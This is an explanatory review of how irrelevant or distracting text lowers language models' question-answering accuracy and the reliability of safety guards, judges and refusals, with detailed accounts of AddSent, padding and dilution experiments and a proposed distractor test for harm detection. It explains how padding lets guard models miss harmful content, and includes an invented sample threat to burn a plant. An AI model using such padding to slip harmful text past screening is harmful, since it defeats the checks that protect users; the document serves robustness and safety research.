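# How irrelevant text affects safety judgments compared with task accuracy in language models

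## What is compared when safety judgments and task accuracy face irrelevant text?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, and platforms use them to catch harmful content such as threats or instructions for making weapons. In both uses, the input usually includes irrelevant text. A customer-service bot receives the whole conversation along with the latest question, and a search assistant pastes ten web pages into the model's input when only one matters. The extra text can make a model answer wrongly or miss a threat that it would have caught in a shorter input. Research on the wrong answers goes back at least to 2017, while most research on missed harm dates from 2025 and 2026.

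A small invented example will do for both. Take this paragraph about a chemical plant:

> The Harrow Lane plant opened in 1974. It makes chlorine for water treatment and employs 210 people. In 2009 the owners replaced its mercury cells with membrane cells.

A paragraph about a plant says that its owners replaced the mercury cells in 2009. A model asked when the owners replaced the cells should answer 2009. Some copies of the paragraph also contain the sentence "Somebody should chain the doors during the night shift and burn the place down." A model that screens text should label those copies unsafe and the others safe. Adding a page on the history of lighthouses around the paragraph leaves the date and any call to burn the plant down in place. This page is a *distractor*, meaning text added to an input that does not change the correct answer or the correct safety label.

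### When added text rightly changes a safety label

For question answering, this condition is fairly easy to meet. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added misleading sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs and required that readers would still judge the original answer correct. Crowdworkers removed any sentence that contradicted that answer. In the plant example, they would remove a sentence claiming that the owners really replaced the cells in 2011, and the contradiction is easy to spot because there is only one date to check.

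*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to safety. A screening model should give a query the same label with or without attached documents, provided that the documents are added "without altering the safety" of the query. That proviso is much harder to check. If the sentence about burning down the plant follows the words "In 2011 police published the threats that the plant had received, among them this one", the paragraph becomes a news report, and many moderators would let it through. Context can also make a harmless sentence unsafe, as when "The side door has no lock" answers a question about how to get in at night and start a fire.

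People do change their labels for reasons like these. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers, and showed only one group the previous comment and the thread title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic. The group without context had called only 11 comments toxic, so those four are more than a third of them. Some of the 13 differences are probably noise, since different people labelled the comments in each group.

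Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built DiaSafety, a dataset made up entirely of cases where a reply's safety depends on the message it answers. They distinguish utterance-level unsafety, where a remark is offensive in any context, from context-sensitive unsafety, where a remark that is safe alone becomes unsafe as a reply. Their example is "I think so", which becomes unsafe when it answers a racist generalisation. DiaSafety holds roughly 11,000 replies, each with the message it answers, and annotators read replies without the message to check that they were safe in isolation. For three of the five kinds of unsafe reply, people also judged the reply together with the message. For the other two (unqualified medical advice and agreement with toxic remarks), the researchers labelled replies largely by software and had people check a random sample. A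 separate classifier that they trained on message and reply together reached an F1 score (a measure explained below) of 84.0%, against 70.6% for one trained on the reply alone. The researchers picked the data for its dependence on context, so the gap doesn't measure how common such cases are. It does show that a screening model that ignored everything around a remark would judge these replies less well, even though distractors could not affect it.

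More recent evidence on requests made to chat models is consistent with this. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 questionable queries with one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe, and found that context had a large effect on human judgments. The effect varied by category. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reused these queries but dropped four of the 45 categories because context made too little difference. Annotators called every query about crimes against children unsafe in both contexts, and their labels barely changed for queries about evading the police, non-sexual explicit content and social stereotypes.

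Unlike these contexts, a page about lighthouses has no bearing on the remark or the request, so unrelated padding is the safest material for an experiment, though it still needs checking. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) took its padding from Wikipedia, ran every chunk through a set of screening models, and discarded any chunk that even one of them marked unsafe. This more or less guarantees that the padding is harmless by itself, but not that the padding and a harmful passage together deserve the label the passage had alone. The filter may also favour text that such models classify as safe unusually easily. The correct label also depends on what is being judged. If an input is unsafe whenever it *contains* a harmful passage, padding does not change the label. If the question is whether the document as a whole is harmful, a reader could reasonably hesitate over one bad sentence in a hundred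 pages. Harm detection here means deciding whether a text is or contains harmful content, so the label stays the same, but a model that has learned some other policy will score worse on these tests than it perhaps deserves.

### Kinds of distractor

Some distractors are a single sentence that resembles the question. Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, produces distractors of this kind. For the plant example, one could be "In 1998 the owners of the Barrow Lane plant replaced its diaphragm cells", which gives a wrong date in wording close to the question's.

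Long unrelated padding does not mislead the model in this way. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) of random letter strings before exam questions, and also tried random web pages as a more natural variant. Safety researchers usually call this arrangement a needle in a haystack, where the needle is the short passage that matters. The padding reduces the needle's share of the input, which is called *dilution*. The harmful sentence about the plant makes up 14 of 42 words, or a third of the input. Adding 378 words about lighthouses reduces its share to a thirtieth.

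Related but unhelpful documents, such as an article on how chlorine plants work that never mentions Harrow Lane, lie somewhere in between. They matter in practice because retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a document collection and paste the results into the model's input, and those results can be on the right topic without containing the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) collected such passages with a keyword search and used a language model to remove any that gave the answer in some form. They compared the rest with random Wikipedia passages and with repeated filler about green grass and blue sky.

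Adding related documents changes the topic, the length and the needle's share of the input at once, so a drop in performance could come from any of them. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of question answering over long documents, separates topic from length by using the related distractors of other questions as the random distractors for each question. The two sets have nearly the same length (medians of 84 and 86 pages with two distractors), so a gap in accuracy between them mostly reflects topic. Chen, Wu and Hu separate length from dilution by repeating the harmful passage until it fills the input, which makes the text longer without reducing the harmful share.

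### Guard verdicts, judge verdicts and refusals

"Safety judgment" covers three different things.

A *guard model* is a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe, usually so that a system can block the unsafe text. Meta's Llama Guard is a common example. A guard model can check what a user sends (an input guard) or what a chat model answers (an output guard). The correct verdict for the plant paragraph containing the harmful sentence is "unsafe", with or without the lighthouses.

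A *safety judge* rates or compares other models' responses, usually in an evaluation. Suppose two chat models are each asked to write a threatening letter to the plant's night shift. The judge reads both answers and says which is safer, or that they tie. For a judge, distractors can be what *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) calls artifacts, surface features of a response that have nothing to do with its safety, such as an apology added to the start of an otherwise unchanged harmful answer. The same model can serve as both guard and judge, as Llama Guard often does, but a guard's error lets a harmful message through, while a judge's error gives the wrong model a better safety score.

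The third thing compared is *refusal*, which is when a chat model declines a request, such as the one for a threatening letter, instead of carrying it out. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A model can recognise harm and still comply, or refuse without recognising harm, so the refusal rate is an imperfect measure of recognition, though people often treat it as one.

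A model can stop refusing harmful requests while its internal states still separate them from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, gave chat models further training on ordinary, harmless data, which made many of them more compliant. The researchers could still identify harmful requests from the internal states of all 138 resulting models, including one that complied with 91.7% of those requests. The cause was training rather than added text, so the result does not carry over directly to irrelevant text. But it shows that a lower refusal rate could mean either that a model no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones or that it still does but fails to refuse.

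A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about a method described in a text for causing fatal car accidents. With no documents attached, the model declined because the activity was harmful. With random documents attached, it replied that they were about gardening and plant management and had no information on the subject. Both replies count as refusals. Irrelevant text can therefore raise a refusal rate without making a model better at recognising harm, and a study that counts refusals without sorting them by reason will report this as an improvement in safety.

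### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model gets right. If it answers 80 of 100 correctly, but only 74 with the lighthouse page added, accuracy has fallen by six points. Accuracy can also stay at 80 while the model loses five questions and gains five others. The *flip rate* includes such changes because it is the share of items whose label changes when a distractor is added, whether or not the original label was right. She and colleagues use it for guards because it needs no correct labels. Where correct labels are available, they separately count the flips that turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

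*F1* has two uses that are easy to confuse. In reading comprehension, it gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "membrane cells" and the model says "new membrane cells", two of the model's three words are correct (precision 2/3), and its answer includes both correct words (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8. For a safety classifier, the formula is the same, but precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags.

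Most studies of guards report *unsafe recall*, the share of truly unsafe texts that the guard labels unsafe. The *false alarm rate* is the share of truly safe texts that it labels unsafe. Suppose a guard reads 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts and flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. Unsafe recall is 80%, the false alarm rate is 10% and accuracy is 85%. After the texts are padded with irrelevant text, the guard flags 50 of the unsafe ones and 4 of the safe ones. Unsafe recall drops by 30 points, but accuracy drops by only 12, to 73%, because the guard makes fewer mistakes on safe texts.

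Accuracy also depends on the share of texts that are unsafe. If only one text in a hundred is unsafe, which is closer to ordinary traffic, padding raises the same guard's accuracy from 89.9% to 95.5%, even though the guard misses far more of the unsafe texts. A 30-point fall in unsafe recall and a six-point fall in question-answering accuracy therefore don't show that safety is five times as fragile. Unsafe recall measures only one class, and it can fall because the guard no longer tells the classes apart (discriminability) or because it has become less likely to flag any text (threshold).

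Safety is also measured less consistently than accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to mark answers as accurate or inaccurate, and it agreed with human annotators on 95 to 96% of a sample of 100, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also had three automated safety judges label responses as safe or unsafe, and the kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.47 to 0.66. The first comparison is between a model and humans and the second is between models, so the figures are not directly equivalent, but small changes in a safety score probably deserve more suspicion than equally small changes in accuracy.

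### Attention, activations and probes

Explanations of these losses involve the model's internal computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Components called *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head gives a score to every token it has access to and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The weight on token *j* is exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the tokens, where *z* is the score. Because the weights must sum to one, adding text reduces the weight on the existing tokens if their scores stay the same. Scores in real heads are less uniform, but suppose a head gives each of 10 harmful tokens a score of 3 and each of 90 others a score of 0. The harmful tokens get about 69% of the weight. With 9,990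 other tokens, they get about 2%.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to predict whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds on new requests, the activations contain that information, though Cao and colleagues point out that the model may not use it. Researchers can also compute a *direction* along which harmful and harmless requests differ, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a *harmfulness direction*, read at the last token of the request, and a separate *refusal direction*, which tracks whether the model will decline. The researchers added each direction to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer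 from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without that question attached, adding the refusal direction makes a model decline requests.

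## What did adversarial reading comprehension find about distracting sentences?

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a span, or run of words, in its paragraph, so a model only has to find where the answer starts and ends. By 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. Jia and Liang doubted that such systems understood what they read. A model that picks a name or date near words from the question would get many SQuAD answers right, and average scores on ordinary questions don't show whether a model works this way.

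They therefore altered the test paragraphs so that this shortcut would fail. They define an *adversary* as a function *A* that takes a paragraph, a question and its correct answer (*p*, *q*, *a*) and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). A model's adversarial accuracy is its average F1 over the altered examples. This score is only meaningful if each altered example is valid, meaning that a person would judge *a′* to be the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*, and is also close to the original, which the paper defines only loosely. All of the paper's adversaries keep the question and answer and add one sentence *s*, giving (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*), so validity only requires that *s* does not contradict the answer. They put the sentence at the end because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the thing it refers to.

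### How AddSent builds a distractor

The main adversary, AddSent, has four steps. One of the paper's examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
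2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
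4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the real answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version survives, the example stays unaltered, which makes the models look slightly better than they are.

AddOneSent skips the selection and adds one surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and, at each position in turn, tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, keeping whichever word most reduces the model's expected F1. This search requires a great many queries and access to the model's probabilities for the possible answers. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

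### How far the scores fell

On a sample of 1,000 questions, AddSent reduced the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. The model with the highest original score, the ReasoNet ensemble, fell from 81.1% to 39.4%, and no model scored above 46.6% under AddSent. Twelve of the models had played no part in developing AddSent. Jia and Liang ran all four adversaries on the other four, which were single and ensemble versions of Match-LSTM and BiDAF.

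| Adversary | Text added | Average F1 of four models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words found by search | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words found by search | 6.7 |

When these four models answered correctly on the original paragraph but incorrectly under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. These errors were therefore mostly due to the distractor itself rather than the longer paragraph.

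AddAny caused the largest drop in scores, but its result is probably the least informative because the search fits the words to one model. Word strings tuned against the single Match-LSTM model reduced its score to 7.6%, but the single BiDAF model still scored 57.1% on the same strings. AddSent's sentences transferred better between models. AddCommon lowered scores by nearly 30 points without deliberately borrowing words from the question, so resemblance to the question can't fully explain the drop. This result doesn't show how ten random common words would affect scores, because a search picked these words for the damage they caused.

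Part of AddSent's effect also comes from how it selects the sentence to add. The sixteen models average 46.6% under AddOneSent, which picks an approved sentence at random. That is a drop of about 29 points, compared with 39 under AddSent.

### Why people seemed to lose 13 points

This test is fair only if the added sentences don't also mislead people. Jia and Liang showed each paragraph and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% under AddOneSent and 79.5% under AddSent.

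Much of the 13.1-point drop in human scores under AddSent comes from scoring people on the worst of up to five attempts. Suppose each group of three workers got 7% of questions wrong at random. The chance that at least one of five groups would err is then 1 − 0.93<sup>5</sup>, or about 30%, even if all five read the same unaltered paragraph. Human errors are less random than this, and not every question had five approved sentences, so the measured drop was smaller than this example implies. The models in the study gave the same answer each time they read the same paragraph, so worst-of-five scoring could lower their scores only if the sentences themselves had different effects.

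People's scores drop 3.4 points under AddOneSent, which gives them a single attempt, so this is the figure to compare with the models' 29-point drop. The added sentence caused 27.3% of people's new errors under AddSent, but most were ordinary slips.

The researchers also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures to check whether the distracting sentences answered the questions. Only one could be read as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning.

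### Overstability and oversensitivity

Before 2017, adversarial examples were mostly altered images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a review by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), reproduces the best-known case, in which noise too faint to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers can define closeness between images precisely. The adversary looks for the image *x′* that causes the largest error within a small distance *ε* of the original *x*, and if *ε* is small enough, the correct label does not change. A classifier fooled this way is *oversensitive*, because it treats two images as different when they mean the same thing.

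Text has no comparable measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang made use of this with sentences like "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which closely resembles a sentence about Tesla moving in 1880 but is not about Tesla. A model that uses it to answer a question about Tesla is *overstable*, because it treats two sentences with different meanings as equivalent.

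A distractor error is overstability when the model fails to distinguish the added sentence from the one that answers the question. It can look like oversensitivity because adding the sentence changes the model's answer when it should stay the same. Padding that resembles nothing in the question can also change an answer, and overstability would describe that error poorly.

The questions that models still answered correctly under AddSent fit this account. Among the BiDAF ensemble's successes, 41.5% of questions shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% among its failures. When the question's exact words already appear beside the real answer, a distractor presumably has little chance of matching the question better. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes but only 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the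 question, which can leave the distractor with almost nothing in common with a short question. So a model may have answered these questions correctly by matching words, and its success is weak evidence that it understood the paragraph.

### Retraining worked until the distractor moved

Jia and Liang tried to make a model resist distractors by training it on paragraphs that contain them. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, skipping the crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by less than a point.

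They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, for example using "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" as a person's name. The retrained model scored 39.2% on this version, compared with 34.3% for the model trained without distractors. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the effects of the two changes using a stronger model based on BiDAF. After training on AddSent's examples, their model scored 79.6% with the distractor at the end and 52.0% with it at the start. Changing the fake answers as well lowered the score to 46.9%, so position accounted for most of the drop. Training with distractors only at the start reversed the pattern, with scores of 79.8% at the start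 and 60.2% at the end.

To address this, they inserted training distractors at random positions and drew fake answers from the whole training set. The model then scored between 76% and 78% on all four adversarial tests and lost about one point on ordinary paragraphs. They gained another two points on AddSent by also marking which words in the question and paragraph were synonyms or antonyms. That information came from WordNet, which AddSent uses to choose its antonyms, so the gain may not carry over to distractors from another source.

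Later studies mostly found that the variety of the training distractors matters. *Power in Numbers* (2024) repeated the experiment with the small transformer ELECTRA-Small. Training with one distractor per paragraph generalised poorly, while training with four or five generalised well to every test except the one with a single distractor at the start. In arithmetic, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with strong distractors helped on problems both like and unlike those in the training set.

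In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that adversarial training almost eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by distracting sentences. The larger model, ELECTRA-base, gave exactly the right answer on 68.9% of AddSent examples before this training and 88.4% after it, close to its 90.0% on ordinary paragraphs. But they trained and tested on the same adversary, and the 2017 model also appeared to recover almost fully on that test. Without a test that moves the distracting sentence, it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real robustness.

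### From paragraphs to arithmetic

The problem persisted in much larger language models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found substantially lower scores on adversarial question answering, including the 2017 examples, than on ordinary SQuAD. When *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four fake paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points.

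By then much of the work had moved to grade-school mathematics, where a model writes out an answer instead of selecting a span. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many versions of each of 100 word problems, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given Claire's age and the difference between them. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The researchers checked by hand that every added sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. They don't seem to have checked whether the sentences were plausible, since this one implies that Claire's father was 14 when she was born.

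OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with a worked example to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the distracting sentence was on the problem's topic than when it was unrelated (63.1% against 80.7%), and lower when it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem than when it used a new name (68.3% against 76.6%). *DAGGER* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics problems in Bangla, where quantities belonging to related people or things caused the most errors.

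The fall from 95% is probably a little exaggerated, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and almost any rewording would lose some lucky successes. They also report that the model solved every version of only 6% of the problems. Like AddSent's score, this is a worst-case measure, with an average of 40 versions per problem.

Simple changes recovered some of the lost accuracy. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. So the model could often solve the altered problem but didn't do so reliably.

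*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) compared a plausible irrelevant clause with neutral filler of the same length. Adding the plausible clause lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 95.0% to 78.0%. Accuracy was 89.8% with filler containing the same numbers and 94.1% with filler containing no digits. Extra length alone had almost no effect, and most of the drop came from what the clause seemed to imply about the calculation.

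The other study, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, examined whether tests of distraction are valid. This post on the forum LessWrong tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with distractors written by a language model. After an auditor removed every distractor that was not truly irrelevant, the drops in accuracy were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two auditors kept only 12% and 36% of the items and agreed poorly about which ones to keep (a kappa of 0.32). With so few items left, the test could have missed a modest real drop. Still, an unaudited test can easily count a model's reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence as distraction.

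### An AddSent for harm detection

AddSent starts from the question because the question determines which sentence the model should find. A guard model isn't given a question, so a harm-detection version would start from the harmful sentence. For the Harrow Lane plant, that is the call to chain the doors during the night shift and burn the place down. Changing a few words, as AddSent does in its first step, gives "Somebody should open the doors during the night shift and cool the place down," which is worded similarly but harmless.

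The ordinary paragraph about the plant should still be labeled safe after this lookalike is added. A guard that flags it is overstable in the 2017 sense, because it treats a harmless sentence as a threat. Developers already train chat models to avoid a related error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes "borderline prompts", which closely resemble unsafe requests but deserve a helpful answer. Meta used them to reduce unnecessary refusals.

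Adding the lookalike to a paragraph that already contains the threat is a weaker test. In SQuAD, the distractor competes with the real sentence because the model has to return one span. A guard doesn't have to choose between them, since one harmful sentence makes the whole text unsafe. If the guard misclassifies the lookalike as a threat, its verdict is still correct, though for the wrong reason, and unsafe recall may even go up. A distractor meant to cause a *missed* threat would more naturally resemble safe text, such as a routine notice about the plant's opening hours. The test should therefore report two results separately: false alarms on safe paragraphs with lookalikes, and unsafe recall on harmful paragraphs with safe-looking additions.

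Most of the controls from reading comprehension carry over, and the validity check needs the most care. Several people should independently label the whole altered paragraph, since context can change the correct label. The researchers should drop items on which the labelers disagree. The human baseline should use one random approved sentence per paragraph, as AddOneSent does. If the researchers also report the worst of five sentences, and the guard's verdict varies between runs, they should run the unaltered paragraph five times. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake that made people look so distractible under AddSent.

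A comparison with neutral filler of the same length would show whether resemblance matters or any extra sentence has the same effect. If someone retrains the guard on examples with distractors, they should retest it with distractors from a different source, placed elsewhere in the text.

In 2017, Jia and Liang could trace 96.6% of failures to the distractor because the model answered with a span of text, and a wrong span showed which sentence had misled it. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't reveal which sentence misled it. Researchers could ask it to quote the passage behind an "unsafe" verdict, but it has nothing to quote when it misses a threat. For those cases, they would have to replace the added sentence with filler and see whether the guard catches the threat again.

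## How much does irrelevant text lower question answering in current models?

In 2017, a single misleading sentence lowered the scores of reading-comprehension systems by about 29 points. Some current models lose almost no accuracy with much longer distractors. Putting 10,000 tokens of random letters before an exam question changes the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by less than a point. But other experiments from 2026 report losses of 20 points or more in strong models, and results on individual questions can change a lot even when the average stays steady.

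### Random letters before exam questions

Zhang and colleagues built their padding from random strings of three to eight letters, excluding English words, so the text was very unlikely to contain a hint or a tempting wrong answer. They made ten texts and placed each before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions without answer options). Eight models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, with either no reasoning or the lowest reasoning setting.

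A model's answers vary between attempts, so each model answered every question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it. For question *i*, the change Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of correct answers with padding minus the share without. Averaging Δ<sub>*i*</sub> over all *N* questions gives the usual change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. The paper adds two measures that keep them apart:

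- *Instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign: (1/*N*) Σ |Δ<sub>*i*</sub>|.
- *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions. If *m* is a tenth of *N*, rounded up, it is −(1/*m*) times the sum of the *m* lowest values of Δ<sub>*i*</sub>.

An invented test with five questions shows how these measures can differ from the average.

| Question | Correct without padding (%) | Correct with padding (%) | Change (points) |
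|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 54% in both columns, so the average change is zero. Instability is (50 + 40 + 10) / 5, or 20 points. A tenth of five questions rounds up to one, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Both measures tend to come out above zero even if padding has no effect. One ignores the sign of each change, so chance differences don't cancel. The other selects the worst tenth of questions, which tends to include those where accuracy fell by chance. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers repeatedly drew both the "with padding" and "without padding" samples from answers given without padding, then subtracted the average result from each measure. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this correction removed 10.6 of the 20.6 points of apparent worst-tail degradation.

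The corrected results below give each model's range over the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 7.4 to 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 5.6 | 5.4 to 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 27.4 |
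| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 | 15.6 to 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 12.2 to 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1 to 13.6 | 10.6 to 34.4 |

Most average changes in accuracy are small, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth of GPQA questions. That tenth is only 19 questions, so the figure is imprecise, but the loss seems real. When the researchers used half of the attempts to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, it was 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8. A small loss can also reflect a low starting score, since GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly to begin with.

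### Which questions change

The questions that padding disrupts differ almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of worst-affected questions had an average overlap (shared questions divided by all questions on either list) of 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for random lists. Noise can't explain these differences, because two halves of the same model's attempts correlated at 0.73 on average.

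Irrelevant text was no more likely to change answers to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. Answers did change more on questions that a model already answered inconsistently (a correlation of 0.21), but they could shift in either direction.

One of the paper's examples suggests how padding leads to errors. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, had to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. With or without padding, it began its reply by choosing 19. Without padding, it then calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected its choice, but with padding it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Calculation errors like this made up 61.6% of the new errors the researchers sampled on MMLU-Pro.

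Letting the model reason before answering greatly reduces the degradation. Even the low reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, though going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The improvement on SimpleQA was smaller (11.8 to 7.6), presumably because reasoning helps more with correcting a calculation than with recalling a fact.

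Even ten tokens of padding had a measurable effect. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped rising after 100 tokens. GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, and the affected questions changed as the padding grew, with the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlating at only 0.08. Random web pages, random tokens, and unrelated questions with their answers all caused instability. The unrelated questions caused the most, perhaps because their format matched the task.

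### Distractors that resemble the question

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report much larger losses. They tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets, of which six are question answering: three involve finding facts in documents, and three involve mathematics, science or logic. The others cover tool use and alignment, where scores also fell. Each question appeared alone and with one of three kinds of distractor:

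- random documents
- unrelated chat histories, taken from real conversations with chatbots
- *hard negatives*, which look relevant to the question but don't help to answer it

For the document datasets, the researchers used the hard negatives that came with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest.

The paper's most prominent figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. It comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose score across all eleven datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. These scores are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest value, and the model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same results fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

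Ordinary averages over the six question-answering datasets give a clearer picture.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.4 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
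| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 59.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.9 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 19.8 |

Random documents lowered these models' average scores by 5 to 14 points, and hard negatives lowered them by 13 to 27. Individual results varied widely. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several news articles, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4.

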